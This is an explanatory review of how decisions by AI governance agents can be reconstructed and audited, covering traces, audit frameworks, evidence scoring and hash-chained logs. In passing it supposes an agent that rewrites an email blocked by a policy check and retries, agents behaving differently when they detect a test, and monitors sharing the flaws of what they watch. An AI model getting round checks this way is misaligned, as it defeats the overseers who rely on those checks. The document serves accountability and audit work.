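# Reconstructing the Decisions of AI Governance Agents After the Fact

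## What it means to reconstruct an automated decision

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to make decisions, or to recommend them to an official for approval. Such a system may approve a purchase, stop a benefit, refuse a loan or flag a breach of the rules. Reconstructing one of these decisions means establishing afterwards which inputs, steps, rules and authorisations led to it. Together, these form the decision pathway. A decision is reconstructable if enough evidence survives to recover its pathway.

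*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that government policies on AI assume someone can identify, at the time of the act, the responsible person, the authority that person gave and the data on which the system acted. But AI agents now act too quickly and too often for any accountable official to review each act as it happens. Much of the review therefore has to happen later, and it depends heavily on the evidence that remains.

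### Governance agents, and the older systems beside them

A governance agent is an AI system that makes, recommends or checks decisions under an institution's rules. Some people use the phrase for an agent that decides on an institution's behalf, and others use it for an agent that monitors other AI systems.

Albania's Diella is a public example of an agent meant to make decisions. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and his government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. Rama's announcement alone is poor evidence that a machine already awards Albanian contracts, because an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, presents AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. Albeu's *After “Diella,”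 “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni.

Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* calls agents that watch other agents "guardian agents". Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers giving AIs weightier work, such as proposing the risk thresholds at which an AI company must run a full evaluation of its own systems. Using agents for oversight does not remove the need for reconstruction, because an agent that flags a breach has also made a decision that someone may later have to explain. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that a failure could do more damage if the monitor's presence had led people to rely on the agents more heavily. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, treats an auditing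 agent's finding as a claim with its own evidentiary chain, which needs the same scrutiny as the records under audit.

Most automated decisions so far have come from systems simpler than agents, which raise the same question. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. The pathway to a decision is found in a different place in each class. Florida's benefits platform ACCESS is hand-coded. An investigator can read the rules its programmers wrote, although thousands of intersecting rules may be too many for anyone to follow. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, a glass-box system, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each variable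 a weight learned from past cases, and auditors can inspect the weights. Amazon's abandoned résumé screener was a black box. It had learned to mark down applications that alluded to women's colleges or sports, and no single rule contained the bias. With general-purpose systems such as large language models, an outside company has usually trained the model, so the institution cannot examine that part of the pathway. With agents, the pathway also includes a sequence of actions.

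### One purchase, step by step

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, in which a language model determines, during the run, which actions to take, how many and in what order. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a run with an invented case in which a company places an order.

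Purchase request PR-2048 asks for a time-sensitive component from a supplier labelled S-17. A run on such a request starts with a prompt, the written instructions that set out the model's role and what to do with the request. The context includes this prompt, documents the software has fetched, the results of earlier steps and any stored notes from past work. The model can draw only on the context and what it learned in training, so if a document never entered the context, the model did not use it.

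A model cannot open a supplier database on its own. It has to make a tool call, in which it writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software carries out the request, and the answer is added to the context. In PR-2048, the agent retrieves version 12 of the supplier evidence, applies version 7 of the purchasing policy and calls a budget tool to ask about a sum of 80,000, which the tool reports as sufficient. Between calls, many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like an account of the decision and may be an accurate one, but its faithfulness (how well it matches what produced the decision) should be tested, not assumed.

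The agent then recommends approval. The surrounding software can keep a trace, a time-ordered log of what the agent read, wrote and did in this run. A manager whose authority is on record reviews the recommendation and commits the company to the purchase, and the purchasing system issues the order. Pang and colleagues insist on storing the recommendation and the commitment as separate events, because only the commitment has consequences outside the system. In a fully automated process, a machine may make the commitment within limits that someone set in advance.

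Human sign-off is easy to overrate. Kaptein and colleagues regard it as one more step in the agent's path. The manager judges whether the purchase is acceptable when the agent proposes it, not what happened earlier in the run, where a violation may already have occurred. A reviewer with a lot of material and little time may also approve the purchase without properly checking it. Kaptein and colleagues also stress that the same agent, given the same task twice, may take different steps. Knowing how a purchasing agent generally works is therefore weak evidence of how it handled PR-2048.

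Pang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two procurement runs that cannot be told apart by their output alone, because both return APPROVE. In the regular run, the agent reads a current supplier alert, applies the valid purchasing policy, gets a successful response from the budget tool and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the irregular run, the alert is stale, the budget call times out, and the approval comes from an informal override.

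Even if the irregular run ended in a good purchase, with a sound supplier and enough money available, the company cannot show that it knew either of these things when it committed to the purchase. It also cannot safely let the same process handle the next request.

### What happened, what made the difference, who had authority

Three questions come up in any inquiry into the irregular run, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others wide open.

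Establishing what happened means identifying events and versions, such as which alert the agent read, whether a newer one had already come out, whether the budget tool responded, and who intervened and when. A trace is the natural place to look, though seldom the only one. In a comparison of common record types, Pang and colleagues rate agent traces strong on the path through model and tools but weak on authorisation. They rate workflow logs, which track the stages a request passes through, weak on the model's path and only partial on authorisation. Provenance records, which document where a piece of information came from, do best on versions of evidence. These ratings apply to categories, and a particular product may do better or worse.

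It is harder to establish what made the difference, because a complete list of what the agent read does not show which items mattered. When the budget call timed out, perhaps the agent treated the missing answer as good news, perhaps it would have recommended approval whatever the tool returned, or perhaps the override alone produced the result. The log is consistent with all three explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what would have happened under other conditions, and the best way to find out, where possible, is to rerun the decision with one condition changed. In the illustration built on PR-2048, a new risk alert about the supplier changes the recommendation from approval to escalation while the purchasing policy stays the same, so the supplier's risk status made a difference. There is no such comparison for the irregular run, which has only a recorded sequence of events.

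Authority depends on the institution, so an investigator cannot establish who had it from a log or a rerun alone. The person behind the informal override may have been a senior manager entitled to intervene, or a colleague in a hurry who was not. For a recorded human approval, Brömme lists what an investigator must verify separately: the approver's identity and role, the scope of the authorisation, the period in which it held, any delegation, and the version of the policy. Much of this information is held outside the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) makes the same point about facts such as whether a licence is valid or whether a required check took place, which are held in authoritative external systems that the software running the agent does not consult.

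A purchasing rule can be valid, in the sense of being the current version, and still not cover a particular purchase, for instance because it applies only below a certain sum or excludes high-risk suppliers. Pang and colleagues therefore separate validity from applicability, both for rules and for grants of authority. A manager with a genuine grant may have approved something outside its scope.

### Records, explanations and justifications

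Arguments about automated decisions often go wrong because one party asks for an explanation and the other hands over a record, or a justification.

A record is whatever the institution kept, such as a log entry, a stored document, or a signature. As Brömme observes, a record can be provably unaltered and still be false, and one that carries an agent's signature can document a breach of policy. A set of records can have a trustworthy outside timestamp and still lack an event that somebody suppressed. Brömme presents a conceptual model and does not test an implementation, but these limits follow from what the techniques do, so an experiment is unlikely to overturn them.

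An explanation has to give someone understanding. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives the example of a bank customer who asks why the bank refused a loan and hears that the algorithm returned a "no". That answer gives a reason but explains nothing. On Besold and Uckelman's account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It need not be strictly true, so long as it approximates the truth. The same answer can therefore explain a decision to one person and not to another. "The budget call timed out" means a lot to the engineer who maintains the tool but very little to a rival supplier. Besold and Uckelman also draw on an existing distinction between explaining the mechanism in general and explaining a single decision. Reconstruction aims to explain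 a single decision, which, except with very simple models, is possible only after the decision has been made.

An auditor should object to the relaxed standard of truth. Sheh and Monteath (2018) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations fit any given decision, much as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, but only one matches the process that produced the decision. They call an account built from the outside, by watching inputs and outputs, a post hoc rationalisation. They accept such an account for the owner of a service robot who wants to know why it took an odd route, but they require the true reason for forensic and compliance work. They add that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. Besold and Uckelman's own test arguably supports the same requirement, because an account that merely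 fits the outcome is not relevant if the purpose of the question is to find out what produced the decision.

A justification shows that a decision was right, or at least that the rules allowed it, but it need not explain how the decision was made. Someone could defend the irregular purchase today by showing that the supplier was sound and the funds sufficient, without explaining how the run arrived at APPROVE. Conversely, a full and accurate explanation may show that the purchase had no proper basis.

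US administrative law has long dealt with this gap. Courts often lack the expertise to judge an agency's decision on its merits, so, as Caputo describes, they check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. In a paper presented as preliminary, Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that take part in governance. One weakness of this otherwise attractive analogy is that a language model will produce fluent reasons whenever someone asks, and Rystrøm and colleagues caution that these may not reflect the basis of the decision. A duty to state reasons is therefore of little use unless someone can check them against other evidence. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internals and monitoring its chain of thought will allow that check.

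### The affected person, the official and the auditor

A person affected by a decision, such as a claimant who has lost a benefit or a supplier who has lost an order, needs enough information to contest it: the facts the system relied on, the rule it applied, and what would have led to another result. A plausible story may be enough for a casual user, but a person preparing an appeal is much closer to Sheh and Monteath's forensic investigator, because an appeal against the wrong reason will fail. In Albania, Rama has promised losing bidders that they can go through every page because the process will be "manually auditable", as Albeu quotes him. If those pages are the tender documents, a bidder could use them to test whether the award was justified, but would also need the records of the run to learn how Diella or Gjoni arrived at it.

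*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that Australian law requires the head of a Commonwealth body to promote the proper use of public resources and to maintain systems of risk oversight and internal control. An official answerable for these duties urgently needs to know who committed the money and under which grant, whether the fault lies with the manager who relied on the recommendation, the department that deployed the agent or the vendor that built it, and whether other purchases have gone through on stale alerts. The official will rarely want every step of PR-2048.

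Auditors and courts need the most. They need the true reason for the decision, the whole record, and evidence that the record is complete. An agent's report on itself cannot provide that evidence because, as Brömme points out, the agent under examination may be the component that reports the action. Auditors also need to know what the agent did not see. In the irregular run, a trace would show that the agent read a supplier alert and then made a decision. If the agent never fetched the newer alert, the trace would not include it, and the auditor would learn of it only from the history of the system that issued it.

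## Formal accounts of what a record must contain

An institution chooses what its systems will log long before anyone knows which decision will be disputed, and it cannot add missing fields to the record once an audit begins. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out in advance what a record must contain.

The problem is older than language-model agents. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an institution to account. They cared more about procedural regularity, which means that the institution fixed its rule beforehand and applied it to everyone. They proposed that an institution commit to its rule cryptographically, so that it could later prove which rule it had used without publishing it. In 2021, Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh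 proposed a broader approach called "reviewability", based on administrative law. They wanted records of the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to its individual decisions and any later investigation. Neither proposal was designed for an agent that chooses its own steps during a run.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for such agents, and first distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. Even excellent auditors could fail to explain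 the irregular purchase if the company's systems kept no record of the override.

The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, given how the paper defines its terms. Auditability is also not enough for accountability, since even a perfectly auditable system is no more accountable if nobody audits it. The more useful part of the paper is its detailed account of the evidence an auditor needs.

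Many companies already have dashboards that trace their agents' prompts and tool calls. Nian and colleagues argue that such a dashboard can show that something happened but may not record approvals or the caller's identity, or protect the record from later editing.

### The audit verdict and its five conditions

On their account, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), each of which needs its own condition.

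| Part of the verdict | Condition it needs | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action under audit | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| c, the context of the action | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; how much of the run falls in the missing phases |
| ν, the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle |
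| r, the component or chain responsible | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures |

A log can list every action and still fail on action recoverability. For example, if it shows that the purchasing agent called the budget tool but omits both the sum the agent asked about and the answer it received, the call counts as covered, but nobody can reconstruct it.

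Gaps in lifecycle coverage are harder to notice. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose log shows that it queried customer records and then sent an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Every entry in the log is accurate, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the email was routine or a successful attempt to get around the check.

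An auditor may be unable to attribute responsibility even when the action and the breach are clear. In another of their examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor can tell which component acted last, but not who set the task or how the add-on came to be used.

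Integrity fails if all this information is in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit. Protection ranges from none, through append-only logs and logs in which each entry carries a digest of earlier ones (so that a change breaks the later links), to signed records that an outsider can verify. Signing an old log protects it only from then on, because someone may have altered it earlier.

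Policy checkability fails when the log lacks a field that a rule depends on, however good it is in other respects.

Nian and colleagues say that each condition can fail while the others hold, but also that some conditions depend on others. These claims are compatible, though the conditions are less independent than the first claim suggests. A log that drops the supplier's data from a tool response fails on action recoverability, while every rule about approvals may still be checkable. If the log drops the approvals, two conditions fail together. When integrity fails, the other four only appear to hold. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete. They argue informally that any sixth candidate is either part of the existing five or a constraint on how to design an audit.

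### Proposition 1, and an order for 80,000 euros

The paper's one formal result concerns structural policies, which are machine-checkable rules such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking a log against such a rule can yield comply, violate, or undecidable (written ⊥).

Let π be the rule and L the log. Write F(π) for the set of fields needed to decide the rule, S(π) for the steps of the run whose entries could supply them, and K(s) for the fields that the log preserves about a step s. In this slightly simplified notation, Proposition 1 reads:

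If S(π) is not empty, and some field f in F(π) is absent from K(s) for every s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The proof relies on the fact that deciding the rule requires every field in F(π) to appear in at least one relevant step. If a field appears in none of them, the set remains incomplete even after pooling everything the log holds about those steps, so the log supports neither "comply" nor "violate".

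Suppose a company requires a named manager's approval for any order above 10,000 euros. The rule depends on two fields, so F(π) = {amount, approver}. The purchasing software logs each order with its number, time, supplier and amount. It logs each approval with the order number, time and status "approved", but has no field for the approver. An agent then places an order for 80,000 euros.

The pooled fields are order number, time, supplier, amount and status. The amount shows that the rule applies, but no field shows who approved the order, so compliance is undecidable. If the company logged a million entries on the next run instead of twenty, the answer would still be ⊥ as long as every entry used the same fields, because the pool of fields would not grow.

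The summary scores would barely reflect the problem. Both steps appear in the log, so action coverage is 100%. If each step takes four fields to reconstruct, the log has all four for the order and three for the approval, so average fidelity is 87.5%.

Even when the record leaves compliance with the rule undecidable, the right manager may well have approved the order. The auditor may find her name in an email or a separate approval system. That evidence then becomes part of the record, and the proposition applies to the enlarged record. But Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can restore the name if it left no trace anywhere.

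They call the result consequential but not deep, which is fair, since it follows almost directly from what "required field" means. Taken literally, a fixed list of required fields is too strict for a conditional rule. An order for 8,000 euros complies whoever approved it, so the amount is enough to decide the case, and the list of required fields has to vary accordingly. A log can also contain every required field somewhere and still leave a case undecidable. If it names the approver of Monday's order but not of Tuesday's, it includes an approver, but nobody can decide whether Tuesday's order complied. An institution can therefore use the proposition to show that a log is bound to fail, but not that it will succeed.

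### Solozobov's maturity model

The company in the example assumed that because it had a log, it had the evidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, calls this the container fallacy. A firewall log may show that the firewall permitted a command but not what the command did to the database behind it. Solozobov therefore treats sufficiency as a relation between a question, a property of the decision and the surviving records, so the same log can be sufficient for one question and useless for another.

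The model divides a decision into eight classes of property:

- actor identity: who or what acted
- principal authority: on whose authority
- action boundary: what the system allowed the agent to do
- policy basis: which rules applied
- decision basis: what the decision rested on
- data and resource touch: which data and resources were involved
- lifecycle context: the surrounding stages of the run and the state it left behind
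- verification strength: how well the evidence stands up to checking

An assessor then puts each property in one of five categories. A property is fully fillable if the evidence is enough to recover it, partially fillable if only some of the evidence survives, and structurally unfillable if no usable evidence survives. It is opaque if it lies inside the model's own reasoning, and conflicting if the records disagree. A fully fillable property scores 1, a partially fillable one 0.5 by default, and an unfillable one 0. An opaque property also scores 1, for reasons explained below. The record's completeness is the average of these scores.

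The model also grades each deployment of an agent on a five-level scale, separately for each property. At the lowest level, staff assemble evidence by hand when someone challenges a decision, which takes days or weeks. At the third, the software captures the named properties by design, and reconstruction takes minutes or hours. At the fourth, the institution has tested the deployment's records against a set of audit questions, and at the fifth it continuously monitors whether the records are sufficient. The overall level is the lowest among the properties that the audit questions test, so a high level on identity does not make up for a low one on policy.

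The software that implements the model is coarser than the model. It merges actor identity with principal authority, which were separate questions in the irregular purchase. It also maps "verification strength" onto whether the output action is recoverable, which is a loose translation at best.

Solozobov ran the software on 140 synthetic scenarios. Conventional rule-based decisions scored 100%. Among the agents, average scores ranged from 94.3%, where a human approved actions within a single platform, to 53.6%, where several agents worked across platforms. These figures show that the software runs and gives repeatable results, but they show very little about real systems, because Solozobov wrote both the scenarios and the scoring rules, and acknowledges that the ranking agrees with the hypothesis by construction. A more important result than the averages is that when several agents worked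 within one platform, the software could hardly find where one decision ended and the next began (it scored 0.13, where 1 is perfect). A method that scores decisions one at a time depends on finding those boundaries.

The software also scored public reports of three incidents in which coding agents issued destructive commands. Each received 57.1%, or (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 7, because two properties were recovered in full, two in part and two not at all, and one was opaque. The two missing properties were always the policy that applied and the permissions in force. Solozobov has not calibrated the five maturity levels on any real deployment, and the category for conflicting evidence has been defined but not put into practice.

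*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion pilot, applied the same software to one sample trace for each of six widely used agent toolkits and protocols. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7% on a stricter count. The only gap common to all six was the reasoning behind the decision. The samples are worked examples that come with the software, not logs of real work, so they are weak grounds for choosing between vendors.

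### Scoring the evidence for one decision

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026), a later paper, sets out a finer score for a single decision. It concerns safety testing, where two tests can have the same reported success rate even though one has a full record and the other has little more than the result. Its eight classes therefore differ from the earlier ones. Four would suit any governance decision: whether the record lets a reader recover the action, the permission for it, the state of the policy at the time, and the agent or person responsible. The other four cover what a monitoring system saw, whether someone could rerun the decision under changed conditions, whether the evidence, taken together, is adequate for the claim being made, and whether the agent might have behaved differently because it detected a test.

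For each class p there is a fixed list R(p) of required pieces of evidence. The score is the fraction that the record contains:

r(p) = pieces present / pieces required

A piece counts only if identifiers tie it to this decision, step and tool call. The main output is the full list of eight scores. The headline figure is the lowest score among the classes the claim depends on, so a detailed record of actions cannot compensate for an empty record of permissions.

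Consider the claim that the 80,000-euro order complied with the approval rule. Evidence of permission requires four pieces: the requested action, the verdict, the rule invoked and the person who authorized it. If the log also identified the rule, it would lack only the person, so r would be 0.75. If the other relevant classes were complete, the headline score would also be 0.75, but the claim would still be undecidable by Proposition 1.

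The minimum stops one class from compensating for another, but within a class, three surviving pieces still compensate for a missing fourth. Solozobov defends the minimum by citing the observation in *Auditable Agents* that a single omitted field can make a whole class of policies uncheckable, but the headline figure falls to zero only when an entire class is empty. The class for joint adequacy also receives a fraction, although it is meant to allow a finding of "insufficient evidence". A score of 0.75 is best read as the share of a checklist that survived, not as a measure of how close the auditor is to an answer.

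So far this metric is a specification. Solozobov's released software checks twelve fields for a whole trace, marks each as present, partial or missing, and averages the results. Four existing traces scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none received the top verdict. The highest score came from a synthetic example built for the purpose. Two public traces, one of a coding session and one of web research, both scored 0.458 but had different gaps, which is a good reason to read the results for each field and ignore the average. Two of the twelve fields describe the assessment rather than the trace, and without them the coding session's score drops from 0.458 to 0.35. None of the four traces contained enough information to support a replay under changed conditions. The lists of required evidence are Solozobov's own judgement, and a study with two independent annotators is still to come.

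### Whether a complete record answers "why"

The five parts of the audit verdict do not include the agent's reasons. Nian and colleagues deliberately limit the record to actions that bear on policy, such as tool calls, approvals and delegations, and leave out the model's internal states. They argue that interpretability need not be a sixth condition because record fidelity largely captures it. This is the least convincing step in the paper. Record fidelity counts the fields needed to reconstruct an action's external effect, so a log could score 100% without recording why the agent preferred one supplier to another. Amazon's résumé screener could have met all five conditions, with every input and score on file under a valid signature, and its bias against women would still not have appeared in the record of any single decision.

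Solozobov argues that auditors should establish the agent's authorisation envelope, meaning the inputs it had, the constraints in force and the outputs open to it, and then check whether the step stayed inside. On this view, they should not try to reconstruct the model's internal reasoning, because that confuses governance with explainability. Checking the envelope is enough for many disputes. For example, if nobody had authority to make a purchase, the agent's reasons for recommending it hardly matter.

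An envelope is not enough when the lawfulness of an act depends on the reason for it. An agent that is permitted to reject bids may still break the law if it rejects one because of the owner's nationality. The courts that Caputo describes require an agency's true reasons, so they would not accept an envelope either.

The maturity model gives opaque reasoning full marks because it accepts the envelope as a substitute, whereas the pilot and the later metric count the reasoning as absent. With seven properties, this disagreement changes the score by 14.3 percentage points. Under the stricter scoring, the rule-based baseline falls from 100% to 85.7%, and the three incidents fall from 57.1% to 42.9%.

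### Thresholds, and rules that a machine cannot check

In the formal definition, a run is auditable if all its measures meet thresholds that the institution sets for the deployment. Nian and colleagues admit that they offer no empirical guidance on where to set them. They say the right level probably depends on the risks, regulations and policies involved, and suggest finding it through expert judgement, regulatory requirements or testing. That is a reasonable, if limited, answer, since a library and a benefits office need different standards.

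But even a well-chosen threshold can pass an inadequate record. If a company's log can be used to check nineteen of its twenty rules, it meets a 95% threshold, yet the remaining rule may be the approval rule. The paper's definition of accountability requires an answer on every relevant rule, so meeting the threshold is not sufficient. An institution would do better to name the fields that must never be missing. Solozobov similarly concedes that an auditor may refuse any record that lacks the actor's authority, whatever its averaged completeness score, and plans to set minimums for individual properties.

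A more awkward problem is that an auditor often cannot calculate some of the measures. The share of relevant actions that appear in the record depends on how many took place, and after a real incident the record may be the only evidence of that. Engineers can count the actions in a test environment, where they know what the agent did. Nian and colleagues recognise the same difficulty for lifecycle coverage, where a phase that never occurred looks the same as one that nobody logged. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open. An auditor can still calculate the share of rules that can be settled from the record, because this requires only the rules and the record. The team has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and its measurements come from separate studies of its own tools.

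The framework covers only rules that a machine can check. It excludes rules such as "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", and most of the standards that matter in public purchasing, such as value for money. Nian and colleagues accept this limit and treat it as a research problem, asking which of these rules could become mechanically decidable and how many extra fields that would take.

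A program can usually check compliance with part of such a rule. For example, it can confirm that the file holds three competing quotes, a written justification and an authorised signature. That would show that the procedure took place, but someone would still have to judge whether the justification was any good. The lesson of Proposition 1 also applies to that person, who cannot assess value for money if the record omits the competing quotes.

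The extra fields add personal and commercial information to the record, but data-protection law requires institutions to keep as little as they need. Nian and colleagues reply that privacy is a reason to design the record better, through selective logging, redaction, encryption or hashed summaries, but they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. If somebody kept the quotes an agent received, for example, a hash can later prove that they are the same ones, but a reviewer cannot compare the prices using the hash alone.

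## What deployed systems record, and whether the record can be trusted

An institution that buys agent software usually uses its built-in logging. Whether a decision can be reconstructed from the log depends on what the software records and on whether anyone could have altered the log or kept something out of it.

### What a usable trace contains

To reconstruct purchase request PR-2048, an investigator would need a trace with at least these contents.

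| Item | What the trace should hold for PR-2048 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | The exact model release and the wording of the instructions in force that day | Nobody can tell whether a change to either one altered the agent's behaviour |
| Full context | Everything the model received at each step, including notes from past work | An investigator may credit the agent with information it never had |
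| Retrieved documents | Version 12 of the supplier evidence, or a reference that still leads to it | A link opens today's version, which the agent never read |
| Tool arguments and results | The sum sent to the budget tool, and its answer or timeout | The call is on file, but not what the agent learned from it |
| Approvals and refusals | Who approved the purchase, under which authority, when, and what that person saw | Nobody can tell who committed the money |
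| Retries and fallbacks | The failed budget call and every later attempt | A second attempt looks like a first one |

The first row is easy to get wrong. A product name may not identify a model, because the provider can change the model behind the name, and editing the prompt can affect an agent's behaviour as much as changing the model can. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that requires the version of the agent software in every record, but it makes the model's identity optional and has no field for the prompt version. It also recommends storing a digest of the agent's configuration at the start of each session, but that digest may not cover the prompt.

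Common logs are weakest in the last two rows. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as identifiable phases. They add that a trace lists what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer how the steps connect.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar gap in financial logs, which typically contain an entry such as "payment executed" but don't clearly link it to what the user asked for or who approved it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company may have a tidy log of its own part, but unless the logs are linked, the user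 cannot show whose agent made the mistake and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

Logs often omit refusals too. B (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* that most logging software writes an entry when an action takes place, so a refused action leaves no record. B proposes logging the decision to allow or refuse, which exists whether or not an action follows. B also claims that refusals are the records people need most often and keep least often. This is an implementer's impression, not a survey result, but it is plausible. In the earlier example of an agent that rewrote a blocked email and tried again, the blocked attempt was the most important event in the run.

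### The scan of six open-source projects

It is hard to know how widespread these gaps are because outsiders normally can't see a company's logs. Nian and colleagues tried to study the question indirectly with Agent Audit, a program written by members of their team. It examines source code without running it and flags patterns associated with security weaknesses. An archived scan covered six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct.

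The program reported 617 findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. It placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

None of these findings is a missing log field. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability. If a tool runs unchecked input, an attacker may be able to make it act in ways that the record misrepresents, and if agents do not authenticate one another, nobody can reliably tell which of them acted. The argument is reasonable up to a point, and they present the scan as a proxy, but a project with dozens of unchecked inputs could still have an excellent log, and secure code does not guarantee that there is any log at all. Some of the six projects are also research software (MLAgentBench is a benchmark, and Generative Agents simulates a small community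 of characters), so the scan is poor evidence about a ministry's benefits system or a company's purchasing software. It supports the modest conclusion that developers of prominent agent projects have often neglected basic precautions. Estimating how many deployed agents keep adequate records would require access to those records.

### A hash chain with three records

Even a complete log is weak evidence if an administrator can edit it without being detected. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, and always produces the same digest for the same text. Changing even one character changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest under a sound modern hash function.

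Each record in the chain includes the digest of the record before it. In Sharif's format the rule is:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record's fields, so the same content always produces the same bytes. SHA-256 is the hash function, and "hex" means that the software writes the hash as 64 characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its field for the previous record's hash is empty.

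Suppose the software logs the irregular purchase in three records. The digests here are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Content | Stored digest of the previous record | Digest of this whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks the budget tool about 80,000 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Budget tool times out | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Informal override; order placed | b204 | e95a |

Anyone can compute the last column from the records, so it is not part of them. To check the chain, an auditor computes the digest of record 1 and compares it with the one stored in record 2, then does the same for records 2 and 3.

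If an administrator changes record 2 to "budget tool reports sufficient funds", the record's digest becomes 41d8. Record 3 still contains b204, so the auditor knows that someone has changed a record.

An administrator who can edit record 2 can usually edit record 3 too. She replaces b204 with 41d8 in record 3, which changes that record's digest from e95a to f03c. The stored digests match again, so the auditor's check finds nothing wrong. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final digest, e95a, could tell that the chain had changed.

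The last record is even easier to change, because no later record contains its digest. The administrator can rewrite the override as a proper approval without changing any other record. She can also delete record 3 and leave a valid chain of two records. The saved copy of e95a would expose both changes.

So the protection against an insider depends largely on where the institution keeps the latest digest. It could send it to an outside timestamping service, its auditor or a public ledger. The protection also depends on how often it does this, since an institution that deposits its digest at midnight has until then to rewrite that day's records. Sharif recommends keeping a digest of each session in a separate system where records can be added but not changed. The format doesn't require this, so a log can conform to it and still have no defence against an administrator who recomputes the chain.

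Digital signatures help if someone other than the administrator holds the key, because the administrator then cannot produce a valid signature for the altered record 2. But if the company holds the key, it can rewrite the records and sign them again. Even if an outsider signs each record, the signatures do not reveal that the last record is missing. A signature added later also does not show whether the record was changed before it was signed, so B would have each record state whether the software signed it at the time of the decision or only when someone retrieved it.

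Hash chains can protect the history of a model as well as the log of a run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained, append-only trail of governance checkpoints and events in a model's life, such as the start of further training or the completion of a deployment. The trail names the person or system behind each event. An investigator could use it to establish how a particular version of the model came to handle purchase requests. Nian and colleagues say the proposal protects the record strongly, but note that it does not cover tool calls, delegation or retries during a run. An institution would need both the model's history and the run logs, with an identifier that links them.

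### Records that were wrong from the start

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If the call to the budget tool timed out but the software enters "budget tool reports sufficient funds" in record 2, it computes the digest from the false text and every check succeeds. The checks also succeed if nobody ever enters the override. The chain then has two records and no visible gap, because the software computes digests only for events that are entered in the log.

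Because an agent that writes its own log could leave things out, the main defence is to have someone else keep a record too. Sharif recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway through which the agent's requests must pass, for all but the lowest levels of assurance. The company that operates the agent will often operate the gateway as well, and it may have a strong incentive to omit or alter entries, so Sharif is too optimistic when he argues that the recorder has no such incentive. A gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it, so it would miss an override that a manager gives by telephone.

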